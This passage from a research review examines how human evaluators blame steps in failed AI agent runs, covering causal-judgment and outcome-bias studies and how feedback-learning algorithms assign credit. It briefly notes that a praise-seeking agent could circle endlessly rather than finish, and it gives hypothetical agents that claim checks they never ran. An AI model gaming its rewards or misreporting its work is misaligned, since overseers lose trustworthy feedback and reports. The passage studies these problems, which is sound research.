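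The order in which an evaluator reads the log may also affect which step they blame. Spellman found that people's judgments depend on both the order of events and the order in which people learn about them, so an evaluator who works backwards from the complaint could blame a different step from one who starts at step 1. Segura and McCloy describe experiments that suggest a smaller effect, in which people still imagined changing the second player's card when the story mentioned that player first.

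Spellman's rule also has exceptions. Gerstenberg and colleagues describe a case from Mandel (2003) in which someone poisons a man, but he dies in a car crash before the poison can kill him. People name the crash as the cause, although the poison had already made his death nearly certain. Mandel proposes that people look for a sufficient event when asked what caused an outcome, and for a necessary event when asked how to prevent it. If that is right, annotators could label a later step when asked what caused a failure than when asked what would have prevented it.

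### What the actor knew

In Spellman's model, an action that can't change the outcome deserves no blame. *When contributions make a difference* (Gerstenberg and Lagnado, 2012) tested this with an invented Olympic sport. Three athletes performed in turn, each scored from 0 to 10, and a team needed 15 points to qualify. If the first two athletes scored only 4 points between them, the team could not qualify whatever the third scored.

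Forty-one people rated each athlete's blame from 0 to 10. When all three athletes had the same score and the loss was already certain, the third received about two points less blame than the average of the other two. When the result was still open, there was almost no difference. The discount also depended on what the athletes knew. In a second experiment with 78 people, the athletes didn't know one another's scores, and the third received as much blame as the others for the same score, whether or not the team could still have qualified.

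An agent's written reasoning sometimes shows whether it knew that a run was lost. Suppose a coding agent writes at step 95 that it can't fix a bug within its 100-step limit, and then submits a careless patch. An evaluator may excuse the patch and look for an earlier fault. The sales agent has no such excuse at step 38, because it believes its table is correct. If people treat agents as they treat athletes, they will judge the email as they would in a run that could still succeed.

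Even when the team was certain to lose and the athletes knew it, the third athlete received more blame for a low score than for a high one. Gerstenberg and Lagnado suggest that people also consider whether the contribution would have made a difference in a similar situation, for example if the teammates had done better. An evaluator may likewise blame a clumsy late step in a run that was already certain to fail. That step would not be a decisive error under the counterfactual test, since correcting it would not have changed the result.

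People seem to consider both choices and their consequences even when money is at stake. In *Blame and praise* (2024), five people voted one after another on how to divide money between themselves and five recipients, who could then reward or punish each voter. The recipients responded mostly to how each person had voted and whether that vote was pivotal.

### Broken rules and recency

Reuter and colleagues examined whom people see as the cause of an outcome when the first of two people to act has broken a rule. In their scenario, Alice and Zoe work for a company whose central computer, unknown to everybody, sends an empty email to a non-existent address whenever two people are logged in at once. One logs in at 9:00 and the other at 9:30, and the computer sends the email. Of the 2,022 people recruited, 1,283 answered a question about who had caused the outcome.

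When neither woman had broken a rule, 43.9% named only the later one as the cause and 39.5% named both. In another version, company policy allowed only Alice to log in during the morning. The policy was meant to keep somebody free to answer the phone and had nothing to do with the email. Zoe broke the policy by logging in at 9:00, and Alice logged in at 9:30. In this version, 62.7% named Zoe as the sole cause and only 14.7% named Alice, who had acted last.

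These answers are about causes, and blame may follow somewhat different rules. When Reuter and colleagues asked a separate group about blame, people mostly gave none to either woman unless one had broken the policy. A bad outcome also made people less willing to name either woman as the cause. When nobody had broken a rule, about 10% said that neither woman was the cause if the computer sent an empty email, compared with 37% if it deleted important customer emails. Annotators who must name a step for every failed run can't answer that no step was the cause.

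If evaluators treat instructions to an agent like company policy, they could blame a failure on a breach that didn't cause it. Suppose the task description tells the sales agent to keep its working files in one folder, and at step 3 the agent saves a file somewhere else. The file does no harm, but an evaluator who notices the breach may stop looking and place the fault at step 3.

In the labels that Qi and colleagues collected, the critical error conflicted with the task's instructions in 52.4% of the customer-service runs and 73.4% of the coding runs, so this question could arise often. Most of those errors may well have caused the failures, since an agent that ignores a requirement often fails the task. But annotators may also find a broken instruction easier to spot than a bad inference, and the labels don't distinguish between the two explanations. Researchers could help separate them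 by adding a harmless breach to some failed runs and checking whether annotators blame it.

### Tracing blame back to the initiator

Harm can also spread because people copy one another. *Who Is to Blame When Spreading Behavior Cascades Into Harm?* (2026) reports four experiments with 1,777 participants in total. Participants traced the harm back through two degrees of separation to the person who started the sequence, and blamed that person for its final consequences. They also took branching into account, and blamed the person who started it more when the harm was more serious.

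Another set of experiments found a similar preference when everyone contributed equally to the result. In *Responsibility for influencing others*, Hu, Gerstenberg and Wu asked 50 people about club members voting on a proposal, some of whom could see another member's vote. Members who knew that others could see their vote averaged 8.3 out of 10 for responsibility, compared with 7.9 for those who didn't know and 7.6 for those who voted independently. The differences are small, and all the proposals passed, so participants were assigning credit, not blame. But in a second experiment with toy gears, which can't know anything, participants also gave the highest ratings to the gear that could turn others.

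The preference for blaming the initiator disappears in some causal chains. In *Attribution of Responsibility Between Agents in a Causal Chain of Events*, Cheung, Qiao and Lagnado (2024) gave 90 people a story in which Adam instructed Ben to attack a woman, and she died. Participants gave Ben 54% of the blame and Adam 46%. In a later experiment, the difference disappeared when Adam had wanted the woman dead, whatever Ben had intended.

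These results may differ because of how much choice the later person had. Ben could have refused, and he did something terrible himself, while a gear has no choice. This explanation is speculative, but it fits an experiment about AI. Carro and Lagnado (2026), in *Human Attribution of Causality to AI Across Agency, Misuse, and Misalignment*, described an AI system that hacked bank accounts for a user. When the user had asked only for money and the AI had chosen to hack, 50 people rated the AI as more of a cause than the user (80 versus 42 out of 100). When the user had ordered the hacking, another group rated the user higher (82 versus 62), although the AI still carried it out.

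Carro and Lagnado then divided the AI into a language model that planned the hacking and a tool that carried it out. In the version where the user had asked only for money, participants rated the tool as more causal than the language model (78 versus 69). Dividing the AI also lowered the user's rating from 51 to 25. Describing an AI as separate parts can therefore reduce the responsibility people assign to its user.

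The higher rating for the tool suggests that evaluators may blame the step that carries out a bad plan more than the step that made it. Wang and colleagues' comparison of human labels with the origins of errors suggests the same, though the annotators' instructions may explain that pattern. But Carro and Lagnado's participants judged parts of a system in a short story, not steps in a log.

### Finding the chain in a log

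Participants in these experiments learn from each story how its events are connected. The rules of the coin game fit into a few sentences, and nearly everything in the story matters to the result. An evaluator of an agent's run first has to find the causal chain among more than a hundred steps, most of which don't matter. Qi and colleagues found that longer runs contained more local errors, so the evaluator has more plausible causes of the failure to rule out. The average accuracy of seven language models at finding the critical step also fell as runs got longer, but this doesn't show how much harder the task becomes for people.

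An evaluator who misses a connection may mistake a causal chain for a temporal one. Research on event segmentation suggests this is more likely when the two steps belong to different phases, like the misread column and the dismissed warning. An evaluator who doesn't connect them will see a small slip followed by an unrelated bad decision, and may blame the later one, as people do in the coin game. Once they see that the misread column explains the warning, they could move the blame back to step 6, because people tend to blame the first event in a causal chain.

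Evaluators may blame a late step because they miss its connection to an earlier one. Researchers could test this by giving two groups the same log and adding one sentence for the second group: "The mismatch at step 14 arose because the figures read at step 6 were in dollars." If the second group blames step 6 more often, at least some late blame comes from missing the connection rather than from a general preference for late events. The added sentence would also draw attention to step 6, so a third group should see an equally prominent remark about step 6 that doesn't mention the mismatch.

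Qi and colleagues' automated fault finder, TrajDebug, reconstructs some of these connections. It groups errors that conflict with the same fact or instruction, wherever they occur in the run, and treats them as one continuing mistake. In the sales run, it would group the misread column with the wrong totals because both conflict with the currency in the spreadsheet. A reader who thinks in phases would instead divide the run by what the agent was doing at the time.

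### Early and late blame in agent runs

The experiments suggest that which event gets the blame depends on the kind of run. The predictions below assume that the evaluator understands how the events are connected, and nobody has yet tested them on people reading logs.

| What happens in the run | Step likely to get the blame | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| A wrong figure passes through routine calculations | The step that introduced it | The later steps follow from it |
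| One agent's false claim spreads to several others | The first claim | People trace spreading behaviour to its initiator |
| The agent breaks an explicit instruction early on | The breach, even if it was harmless | A broken rule can outweigh recency |
| A reliable check finds an error and the agent overrides it | The override | It causes the largest drop in the chance of success |
| Two agents work separately and their results don't match | The later result | The outcome was still open after the first |
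| The agent chooses to carry out a plainly harmful act | The act itself | People often blame the one who does the harm |

People blamed the last step in the coin game but not in the case of the man who arrived late. Most people named Zoe as the cause, although Alice logged in after her. In the game show, always blaming the last step would mean blaming Barry even when Allen's poor performance had left him with almost no chance.

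Fault labels from real runs are weak evidence for the rule, because their position depends heavily on the task and the labelling convention. Naagarajan and Streif (2026), in *Structural Baselines Matter for Agent Failure Detection and Attribution*, found that always naming the last step was correct for 67% to 96% of the failures they examined. In most of their customer-service runs, the agent had simply stopped while it could still have completed the task. These runs contain no harmful action to mark, so by convention the label goes on the point where the agent stopped. Naagarajan and Streif could confirm a decisive step by replaying the run in only 66 of 596 failures, and for those, naming the last step did little better than chance.

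Evaluators can also label a late step because the error really happened there. Qi and colleagues found that critical errors in their runs often came in the middle or later, because the agents spent the early steps talking to customers or exploring code before making any important decision. In Zhao and colleagues' coding runs, however, the decisive errors tended to come early. To show that evaluators prefer late steps, researchers would need runs in which they know where the error began and vary how far that step is from the end.

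## Endings, trends and knowledge of the outcome

An evaluator usually knows how a run ended before choosing a step to blame, and this can distort the judgment. The evaluator may give the ending too much weight when judging the whole run. Knowing the ending may also make a reasonable earlier decision seem careless, or a careless one seem sound. Most of the evidence comes from experiments on pain, noise, surgery and gambling. One recent experiment put people in charge of two AI advisers, but it did not require them to read an agent's log.

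### Peaks, endings and trends

In 1993, Fredrickson and Kahneman showed people short film clips and had them move a slider to report how good or bad they felt from moment to moment, then rate each clip as a whole afterwards. According to *From Experience to Memory*, the most extreme moment and the final one together best predicted the overall ratings. Psychologists call this the peak-end rule. The length of an experience hardly affects how people rate it, a finding known as duration neglect.

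*Prolonging Medical Procedures to Exploit the Peak‐End Rule* describes another early experiment, in which people held a hand in painfully cold water (14°C) for 60 seconds. Later they repeated this, but kept the hand in for another 30 seconds while the water warmed to 15°C, which most still found painful. When they had to choose which experience to repeat, most picked the longer one, although it included all the discomfort of the shorter one.

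The peak-end rule has held up well. Alaybek, Dalal and colleagues (2022), in *All's well that ends (and peaks) well?*, combined 174 results and found a strong correlation between the peak and end of an experience and people's overall rating of it (r = 0.58, 95% confidence interval 0.49 to 0.66). Duration had almost no effect. However, the average over the whole experience predicted ratings about as well as the peak and end, so the results don't show that people ignore the rest of it.

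People also respond to whether an experience is getting better or worse. *On the Making of an Experience* (Ariely and Zauberman, 2000) describes an experiment from 1998 in which people rated a series of painful stimuli as worse if it grew stronger (2, 3, 4, 5, 6) than if it stayed constant (4, 4, 4, 4, 4). They rated the constant series as worse than one that grew weaker (6, 5, 4, 3, 2), although all three add up to 20. The peak-end rule explains why the rising series was the worst, since its peak and end are both 6. But if the peak and end count equally, the other two should tie, because 6 and 2 also average 4. The trend therefore seems to matter as well, although Alaybek and colleagues found that it predicts ratings less well than the peak and end.

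It is less clear how far this applies to somebody reading a log. *End-of-visit experience and patient trust in traditional Chinese medicine outpatient care* (2026) reviews evidence that the influence of the peak and end weakens within weeks. It also cites a study in which people's average feelings over a day best predicted how they rated it, and the end of the day hardly mattered. *Mental effort and discomfort* reports that when people did a demanding mental task, the average, the peak and the end each helped predict how much effort they remembered. An evaluator doesn't live through the agent's run, and assesses its quality rather than how it felt.

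Duration neglect may also depend on the format of the information. Liersch and McKenzie (2009), in *Duration neglect by numbers*, report that it appears with numbers and disappears with graphs. A log is mostly text and numbers, so an evaluator might take too little notice of how long an agent was stuck, and thirty steps of failed attempts could leave much the same impression as five.

### Judging an experience in parts

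Ariely and Zauberman asked what happens to these effects when an experience comes in separate parts. They illustrated their answer with a rule that rates an experience halfway between its average and its final value. A series that rises from 4 to 9 has an average of 6.5, so its rating is 7.75. The same series in reverse has the same average but ends at 4, so its rating is 5.25.

If the rising series is divided into three parts, {4, 5}, {6, 7} and {8, 9}, the rule gives them summary values of 4.75, 6.75 and 8.75. Ariely and Zauberman propose that people remember only the summary of each part once it is over, and judge the whole by the average of the summaries, which is 6.75 here. The parts of the falling series get 8.25, 6.25 and 4.25, which average 6.25. If each value is its own part, the overall judgment is the plain average of the series.

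| Division of the series | Rating when rising | Rating when falling | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| One whole | 7.75 | 5.25 | 2.5 |
| Three parts | 6.75 | 6.25 | 0.5 |
| Six parts | 6.5 | 6.5 | 0 |

Their first experiment tested this by playing 54 students annoying sounds, similar to an emergency broadcast signal. Each sound consisted of ten five-second pieces of varying intensity. The sounds followed four patterns (rising, falling, falling then rising, and rising then falling), all with the same total intensity. The students heard each pattern once without interruption and once with silent gaps that divided it into five parts. After each sound, they rated how annoying it had been from 0 to 100.

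Sounds with a rising ending averaged 81.48 without gaps and 74.31 with them, while sounds with a falling ending averaged 51.34 and 58.84. Dividing the sounds with short silences therefore cut the difference between the two kinds of ending from about 30 points to about 15. This reduction fits the proposal that people give less weight to the overall pattern when an experience has parts, but the ending still mattered a good deal.

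Some of the students also rated their annoyance continuously by moving a marker on the screen. This had a similar effect, with a difference between rising and falling endings of 18.5 points, compared with 27.6 for students who gave only a final rating. Ariely and Zauberman suggest that continuous rating led students to divide the sounds for themselves. But *How we remember the emotional intensity of past musical experiences* reports that Fredrickson and Kahneman had found similar overall ratings whether or not people also rated continuously, so the effect may not be general.

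The second experiment is closer to judging performance. In it, 120 students were told that a computer had picked shares to suit their preferences, then watched the shares' values rise or fall as bars on a screen. They rated their satisfaction with their performance as investors. The pattern of rises and falls affected their ratings less when the bars moved in five distinct steps than when they moved smoothly, and also less when the students rated their satisfaction throughout. *Differential partitioning of extended experiences* (Ariely and Zauberman, 2003) reports four more experiments with broadly the same result. Breaks at the high or low points of an experience also influenced the overall evaluation. All six experiments come from the same two researchers, so the evidence about dividing an experience is much narrower than the evidence for the peak-end rule.

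Suppose the agent in the sales example reads the currency correctly this time, and an evaluator would give each of its first 37 steps 8 out of 10. At step 38, the agent emails the table to someone who has left the client for a competitor, and each of the last three steps gets 2. The forty steps average 7.55. Under the simple rule, an evaluator who judges the run as a whole gives it 4.8, one who divides it into the four phases gives it 6.7, and one who divides it into eight blocks of five steps gives it 7.4.

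The four phases produce a lower rating than the eight blocks partly because the last phase is short. It contains only a tenth of the steps but is one of four parts, so a bad ending counts for more. The rating therefore depends on where an evaluator divides the run as well as how finely. A developer comparing two agents' ratings would want to know whether the evaluators divided both runs the same way.

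None of these ratings is automatically right. Giving a client's figures to a competitor may deserve a very low rating, however well the agent built the table. Dividing a run reduces the extra weight evaluators give the ending, whether or not that weight is justified. This is helpful for judging the agent's general competence, but less helpful for judging how much harm it did.

### Judging a decision by its outcome

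Outcome bias is the tendency to judge a decision by how things turned out instead of by what the decision maker could have known. Baron and Hershey (1988), in *Outcome Bias in Decision Evaluation*, asked twenty students to rate medical decisions from −3 (incorrect and inexcusable) to 3 (clearly correct). In one case, a 55-year-old man with chest pain could have an operation that would relieve the pain and raise his life expectancy from 65 to 70, but 8% of patients died from it. His physician decided to go ahead. The students rated this decision 0.85 on average when the operation succeeded and −0.05 when the man died, although the risk was 8% either way.

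The students might have suspected that the physician knew more than the description included, so Baron and Hershey also used gambles on a fair roulette wheel with known odds. Students rated these on a scale from −30 to 30. A man who gave up a certain $200 for an 80% chance of $300 received an average rating of 7.5 if he won and −6.5 if he lost. The result affected his rating even when he refused the gamble and took the $200. He then received 15.1 if the gamble would have lost and 9.3 if it would have won.

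*Outcomes Affect Evaluations of Decision Quality* (Aiyer, Kam and colleagues, 2023) repeated the heart-operation case with 692 people, each of whom saw only one version. Ratings of the physician's decision averaged 1.81 after a success and 0.45 after a failure. When the patient had made the decision himself, the averages were 1.76 and 0.90. These effects are large, and larger than in the original study, where students saw both versions and sometimes remembered their earlier answers.

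The two studies differ on whether people regard the bias as a mistake. Baron and Hershey asked eight students whether they should have considered the outcome, and seven said no. In the replication, the average answer to a similar question was above 4 on a five-point scale, where 5 meant the outcome definitely should count. Much of the effect may therefore reflect a belief that a fair judgment takes the outcome into account. Still, those who said outcomes shouldn't count also rated the successful decisions higher. Telling evaluators to disregard the ending may not be enough, and some developers may prefer to hide it from them.

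### When the outcome is good evidence

It is often sensible to consider the outcome, because a bad outcome is evidence about a decision when the judge doesn't know everything the decision maker knew. Baron and Hershey discuss an earlier study in which nurses read about a colleague's poor work, such as leaving a bed railing down. The nurses held the colleague more responsible if the patient then fell out of bed. This could be outcome bias, but the fall may also be a clue that the patient wasn't alert, which the colleague should have noticed.

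An example with invented numbers shows how strongly a run's failure can suggest a careless decision. Suppose an agent's decision at a given point in a run is careless 20% of the time. Runs fail half the time after a careless decision and 10% of the time after a sound one. Out of 100 runs, 10 of the 20 with a careless decision fail, as do 8 of the 80 with a sound one. An unbiased evaluator who knows only that a run failed should therefore raise the estimated chance of a careless decision from 20% to 10 in 18, or 56%.

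But this reasoning applies only when the evaluator can't see how the agent made the decision. A complete log shows almost all the information the agent had. An evaluator who has read it and found a decision reasonable can learn little more about that decision from the failure. Evaluators should rely more on the outcome when the log is incomplete, as the logs in Who&When are.

An evaluator also needs the outcome to find a decisive error, since only a failed run can contain one. Someone who traces a wrong total back to a misread column is using the outcome properly. If they then call the agent reckless, they need a reason beyond the outcome, such as a clear heading that the agent ignored. Many annotation forms record only a step number, so they don't show whether the annotator meant that the step caused the failure or that the agent should have known better.

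### Seeing the failure coming

Hindsight bias is the tendency to overestimate how predictable an outcome was once we know it. Fischhoff's *Hindsight ≠ foresight* (1975, reprinted 2003) introduced the standard experiment. Students read about 150 words on a war that began in 1814 between the British and the Gurkas of Nepal, then estimated the probability of four possible outcomes. Those who read only the description gave a British victory an average probability of 33.8%. Another group, who read an extra sentence saying the British had won, gave it 57.2%.

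Fischhoff repeated this with other events, including near-riots and cases from psychotherapy, and with outcomes that hadn't happened. In all 24 comparisons, people thought an outcome more likely if they believed it had occurred, by an average of 10.8 percentage points. In a second experiment, he asked people to answer as they would have if they hadn't known the outcome, and they still overestimated how much they would have foreseen.

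Students' beliefs about the outcome also affected which facts seemed important to them. The description included the statement that British officers "learned caution only after sharp reverses". Students rated its relevance at 5.78 out of 7 if they believed the British had won, and at 4.11 if they believed the Gurkas had. Those who didn't know the outcome rated it at 4.28.

FORRT's *Hindsight is not equal to foresight* lists a successful replication of Fischhoff's study with 890 people and two failed ones, from 2024 and 2025. Hindsight bias has also appeared in many other studies, so the two failures are better evidence that its size varies than that it doesn't exist.

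Evaluators of failed runs may overestimate the importance of warnings for the same reason. The warning at step 14 of the original sales run seems obviously important to someone who knows that the client received a wrong table. But in Zhao and colleagues' coding runs, error signals were about as common in successful runs as in failed ones. A reader who didn't know the ending might have passed over the warning, as the agent did. The agent may still deserve criticism for dismissing it without checking, since that was a poor decision whatever happened later.

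Baron and Hershey thought that hindsight could contribute to outcome bias. A failure that looks predictable makes the decision behind it look worse. However, Blank, Diedenhofen and Musch, in *Looking back on the London Olympics*, describe hindsight bias and outcome bias as independent effects. If they are right, an evaluator could correctly judge how foreseeable a failure was and still judge the agent too harshly because it failed.

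### Remembering steps that never happened

Knowing what came later can even change what people think they saw. Papenmeier, Brockhoff and Huff (2019), in *Filling the gap despite full attention*, showed 64 students short clips from a football match. Each clip showed a player about to kick or throw the ball, then cut to another view. Half of the clips left out the last four frames before the cut, and with them the moment the player touched or released the ball. The students knew this, and their only task was to say whether they had seen that moment.

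For some students, the second view always showed a plausible consequence, such as the ball in flight. These students were more likely to report seeing a missing moment than those who saw something unrelated, such as players getting ready for a free kick. They made this mistake even when they had to respond immediately, and they were not especially unsure of their false reports. In a second experiment with forty students, the effect appeared when the ball was in flight after the cut, but not when the screen went white. The students therefore seem to have inferred the kick from its consequence rather than predicted it from the player's movements.

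People do something similar when they read. Papenmeier and colleagues give an example in which people read that Mary poured water on a bonfire, and then that the fire went out. Readers infer that the water put it out, although the text doesn't state this. *How does it end?* (2024) reports that seeing the end of a larger event, made up of several smaller ones, also leads viewers to fill in parts they never saw.

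This could make omissions in a log hard to notice. Suppose an agent writes "Totals verified, now building the table" but never ran the check. Readers would expect a table after a successful check, so seeing the table may lead them to remember a check that never happened. An evaluator can search the log for the check, whereas the students couldn't replay the missing frames. But people search only when they have doubts, and the students' confidence suggests that evaluators may have none. A bad ending could instead lead readers to remember a blunder that isn't in the log. Both possibilities need testing with agent logs.

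### Correcting the wrong decision

In *Biased Error Attribution in Multi-Agent Human-AI Systems Under Delayed Feedback*, Parakh and Feigh (2026) studied what people change after a bad result when several decisions and two AI systems could have contributed to it. Each participant commanded one side in a naval battle game, with five aircraft and up to seven minutes to defend their own carrier and attack the enemy's. Once a minute, one AI adviser recommended how many aircraft should defend and another recommended how many should attack. The player had 30 seconds to decide and could overrule both. A final score appeared at the end.

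Thirty people took part, and Parakh and Feigh analysed data from 26, all of whom played video games. Each played six games that counted. Only some players saw how confident the advisers were, and the difficulty varied from game to game. The advisers were well trained in the medium and hard games and poorly trained in the easy ones. Parakh and Feigh pooled these conditions because the smaller groups had only five or eight people.

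The advisers' usual recommendations weren't the best available. Players tended to score higher when they sent aircraft to the defence late and a few at a time, but the defence adviser favoured sending several as soon as the enemy arrived. The timing of the attack had less effect on the score, so after a bad game a player would usually have gained most by changing the timing of the defence.

Many players changed the timing of their attack instead. Among players who kept the same defensive strategy, those who had attacked early often switched to attacking late after a bad game, but were more likely to keep attacking early after a good one. This difference was statistically significant (p = 0.002) and remained so when the analysis included players who had made moderate changes to their defence. Parakh and Feigh suggest that players blamed a loss on having too few aircraft in defence and therefore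 held some back from the attack, without reconsidering when to send the defenders.

Players sometimes changed their overall strategy after a bad game, particularly if they had concentrated on attacking or followed the defence adviser's approach. But the changes were reliably in one direction only when the result was extreme. Players became more cautious after losing by at least four points than after winning by at least four (p = 0.043), but with a threshold of one point the difference wasn't significant. Those who became more cautious often moved further from the approach that scored best.

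Parakh and Feigh conclude that people who receive feedback late often fail to identify the decisions that caused a bad result, and tend to blame one of the advisers. The claim about blame goes beyond the evidence. The players answered questions about which adviser had made mistakes, but Parakh and Feigh infer blame from what the players changed instead of analysing those answers. A player could have delayed the attack as an experiment without blaming the attack adviser.

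The order of the games is another problem, because bad scores came mostly from hard games, and the game after a hard one was always easier. Some changes of strategy may therefore have been responses to a weaker enemy, which players could see on the screen. Each player also contributed several pairs of games, which the tests treat as separate observations. Players got some feedback during each game too, because a running score was visible throughout. The "best" strategy is only the one that did best in these games, as Parakh and Feigh acknowledge.

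The study is still useful because developers do something similar. A developer who sees a run fail may rewrite an instruction or replace a component without reading the log closely, then run the agent again. Like the players, they may change whatever is easy to adjust and seems connected with the bad result. An evaluator with the full log and no time limit has a better chance of finding the cause, but we can't tell from the study how much better.

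### A bad ending and a lucky one

The agent that sent the table to a competitor had taken the address from the company's contact list, which was out of date. If the agent could not have known this, its decision at step 38 was as sound as the 37 before it. An evaluator who uses the outcome well will conclude that the list is unreliable and needs fixing, while one with outcome bias will call the agent careless. An annotator who has to name the faulty step will probably choose step 38, because the form doesn't offer the contact list as an answer.

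Knowing the outcome could also lead an evaluator to blame an earlier step. Suppose the agent opened an old message at step 12 in which the contact mentioned "a possible move in the spring". Hardly anyone reading about sales figures would have stopped at that remark. After the leak, it looks like the most important line in the log, and the evaluator may decide that the agent went wrong by reading on. Knowledge of the outcome can therefore shift blame toward either step, because the ending draws attention to step 38 and hindsight makes step 12 look worse.

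One could measure both effects by giving two groups of evaluators the same first 38 steps with different endings. One group would see the message reach the client, and the other would see it reach the competitor. Both groups would rate how reasonable each step was at the time. Any difference in their ratings of steps 12 and 38 would be due to the ending, since the agent did and knew the same things in both versions.

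Luck can also hide a bad decision. Suppose the agent again dismisses a warning about the totals without looking into it, but this time the table is correct and the warning came from an outdated reference figure. The client is pleased and the run passes. An evaluator may credit the agent with recognising a false alarm, although nothing in its reasoning shows that it did. The counterfactual test finds no fault in a run that passed, and researchers who collect only failures will never see this run.

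Runs like this may not be very rare. In 8% of the successful runs that Zhao and colleagues compared with failures, the agent didn't respond to any error signal while it could still have recovered. Some of those signals were presumably harmless, and in some runs the agent may have had a good reason to ignore them. To find out which agents were lucky, an auditor would have to check what information each agent had when it ignored the signals, without counting the run's success in its favor.

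## How learning systems assign human feedback to steps

A training algorithm usually applies human judgments about a run as given, including mistaken ones that a developer could question. It makes a blamed action less likely and a praised one more likely, so the harm from a misplaced judgment depends on how the algorithm connects judgments to steps. Some early systems learned from people who watched the agent live. Later ones often learn from judgments on recorded clips, single steps or whole runs.

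### Feedback from a live trainer

*Interactively Shaping Agents via Human Reinforcement* (Knox and Stone, 2009) introduced TAMER, a method for training an agent through a person's approval and disapproval. The trainer watches the agent on a screen and presses one key for good behaviour and another for bad. TAMER builds a model that predicts the trainer's feedback for each action in each situation, and the agent chooses the action with the highest predicted feedback. TAMER does not learn from periods without feedback, because the trainer may have stopped paying attention.

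Knox and Stone argued that an attentive trainer removes most of the credit assignment problem. Someone who sees a bad move in Tetris can foresee the trouble it will cause and give feedback without waiting for the final score. In their Tetris experiment, the agent placed less than one piece per second, so trainers could judge each placement separately. By the third game, the agents trained by nine people cleared an average of 66 lines per game. The other methods that Knox and Stone list had cleared at most five lines by then, although some eventually reached hundreds of thousands.

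Their second task was harder to judge. A simulated car had to rock back and forth to climb out of a valley, and it chose a new action about every 150 milliseconds. Nobody can respond to single actions at that speed, so TAMER spreads each signal over several recent steps. It treats the trainer's delay as random, with a probability density f(x) for a delay of x seconds. If step i began tᵢ seconds before the signal and ended tᵢ₋₁ seconds before it, the step's credit is

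cᵢ = ∫ f(x) dx, taken from tᵢ₋₁ to tᵢ.

This is the probability that the trainer was responding to that step, and the credits of all the steps add up to 1.

Suppose each step lasts 0.25 seconds and the delay before feedback is equally likely to be anywhere between 0.2 and 0.8 seconds. A step's credit is then the number of seconds of that range it covers, divided by the range's full length of 0.6 seconds. *Interactive Learning from Policy-Dependent Human Feedback* (MacGlashan, Ho and colleagues, 2017) gives this range as typical, while Knox and Stone used 0.2 to 0.6 seconds for the car.

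| Step | Seconds before the signal | Part of the delay range covered | Credit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Latest | 0 to 0.25 | 0.05 | 0.083 |
| Second latest | 0.25 to 0.50 | 0.25 | 0.417 |
| Third latest | 0.50 to 0.75 | 0.25 | 0.417 |
| Fourth latest | 0.75 to 1.00 | 0.05 | 0.083 |

The two middle steps therefore have five times as much influence on the model as the other two. Knox and Stone assume that each signal refers to a single step. They admit that this will sometimes be wrong, but expect little harm because several recent steps share the credit. In the car task, with nineteen trainers, the agents on average spent less time reaching the hilltop over twenty attempts than two tuned versions of a standard learning algorithm.

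### If trainers wait for an event to end

TAMER's formula works only if the trainer's delay doesn't depend on what the agent is doing. If people instead wait until a meaningful unit of activity ends, the delay depends on how much of the unit was left when the mistake happened. Suppose the agent makes a mistake in the first step of a two-second unit, and the trainer presses the key half a second after the unit ends. With the credits in the table, half the blame goes to the last two steps of that unit, half to the first two steps of the next one, and none to the mistaken step, which began 2.5 seconds before the signal.

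Extending the delay range to three seconds would include the mistake, but the mistake would get only about 9% of the blame, no more than each of ten other steps. It might be better to find where the event began and ended, and spread the blame over that event alone.

It is unclear how often trainers wait like this. Knox and Stone took their minimum delay of 0.2 seconds from experiments on visual search, which measure how fast people respond to a display rather than when they choose to judge an activity. Levine and colleagues found that viewers mark endings more readily than beginnings, which makes waiting plausible, but those viewers were marking boundaries rather than expressing approval.

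Existing data might settle whether people tend to give feedback just after an event boundary. In *Facial Feedback for Reinforcement Learning* (Li, Dibeklioğlu and colleagues, 2020), 561 visitors to a science museum trained agents to play a version of Super Mario Bros. The team recorded when each person gave feedback and what the agent was doing at the time. Researchers could have other people mark event boundaries in the same games and compare them with the timing of the feedback.

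A system that attaches a complaint to the agent's last action makes much the same assumption as TAMER, even though someone reading a finished log has no reaction time to correct for. Knox and Stone knew of this limitation and left tasks with hidden behaviour or delayed results for future work.

### Feedback that depends on the learner

TAMER also assumes that a trainer judges an action the same way regardless of how the agent usually behaves. MacGlashan and colleagues tested this by asking people online to train a virtual dog to reach a yellow square quickly without crossing any green ones. After each step, participants gave feedback on a slider from strong punishment (−50) to strong praise (50).

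The dog's behaviour was scripted. In the first two rounds, some participants saw a bad dog that walked straight across the green squares, some saw one that took a needlessly long route around them, and the rest saw one that took the best route. In the third round, every dog took the long route. Participants who had seen the bad dog rated the first step of this route 9.8 on average, compared with −18.3 from those who had already seen the long route and −10.8 from those who had seen the best route. Ratings varied widely within each group, so the difference between the first group and the other two is clearer than the first group's positive average.

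MacGlashan and colleagues conclude that feedback resembles what reinforcement learning calls an advantage:

A(s, a) = Q(s, a) − V(s).

Q(s, a) is the reward the agent can expect if it takes action a in situation s and then behaves as usual. V(s) is the reward it can expect if it also chooses its action in s as usual. Suppose the sales agent gets a warning that the totals don't match, and its chance of success is 20% if it ignores the warning, 50% if it mentions the mismatch to the client, and 90% if it looks for the cause. Mentioning the mismatch then has an advantage of about 0.3 (0.5 − 0.2) for an agent that nearly always ignores warnings, but about −0.4 (0.5 − 0.9) for one that nearly always looks for the cause.

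The COACH algorithm treats human feedback as an estimate of the advantage and adjusts the agent's behaviour directly. It also keeps a fading record of earlier actions, so feedback can affect steps before the latest one. The trainer can choose how quickly the record fades, which might help someone who judges whole events. But older steps still get less credit because they are older, so a serious early mistake may receive little of the blame.

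*Convergence of a Human-in-the-Loop Policy-Gradient Algorithm With Eligibility Trace* (Shah, Halpern and colleagues, 2021) showed that COACH can settle on poor behaviour even when feedback is consistent. It proved that a revised version converges for three kinds of feedback: the immediate reward for an action, whether the action matches what the trainer wanted, and the action's advantage. The proof doesn't cover trainers who switch between these kinds or give inconsistent feedback, as real trainers may.

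Another problem arises if an agent tries to collect as much praise as possible. Knox and Stone (2014) found in *Framing Reinforcement Learning from Human Reward* that people tend to give more positive feedback than negative. In a task that ends when the agent reaches a goal, an agent that values future praise can therefore collect more of it by going round in circles than by finishing.

If evaluators of agent runs behave like the dog trainers, their labels could become inconsistent as the agent improves. An evaluator might praise an early version for mentioning a mismatch and criticise a later version for only mentioning it. A reward model trained on both labels, with no input identifying the agent's version, would receive contradictory feedback on the same action. Developers could check for this by having evaluators relabel some old runs.

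### Clips, first errors and whole runs

Many systems avoid the problem of reaction time by asking people to judge recordings. Christiano and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, showed people pairs of clips, each one or two seconds long, and asked which showed better behaviour. They trained a reward model on the answers by assuming that

P(clip 1 preferred) = exp(R₁) / (exp(R₁) + exp(R₂)),

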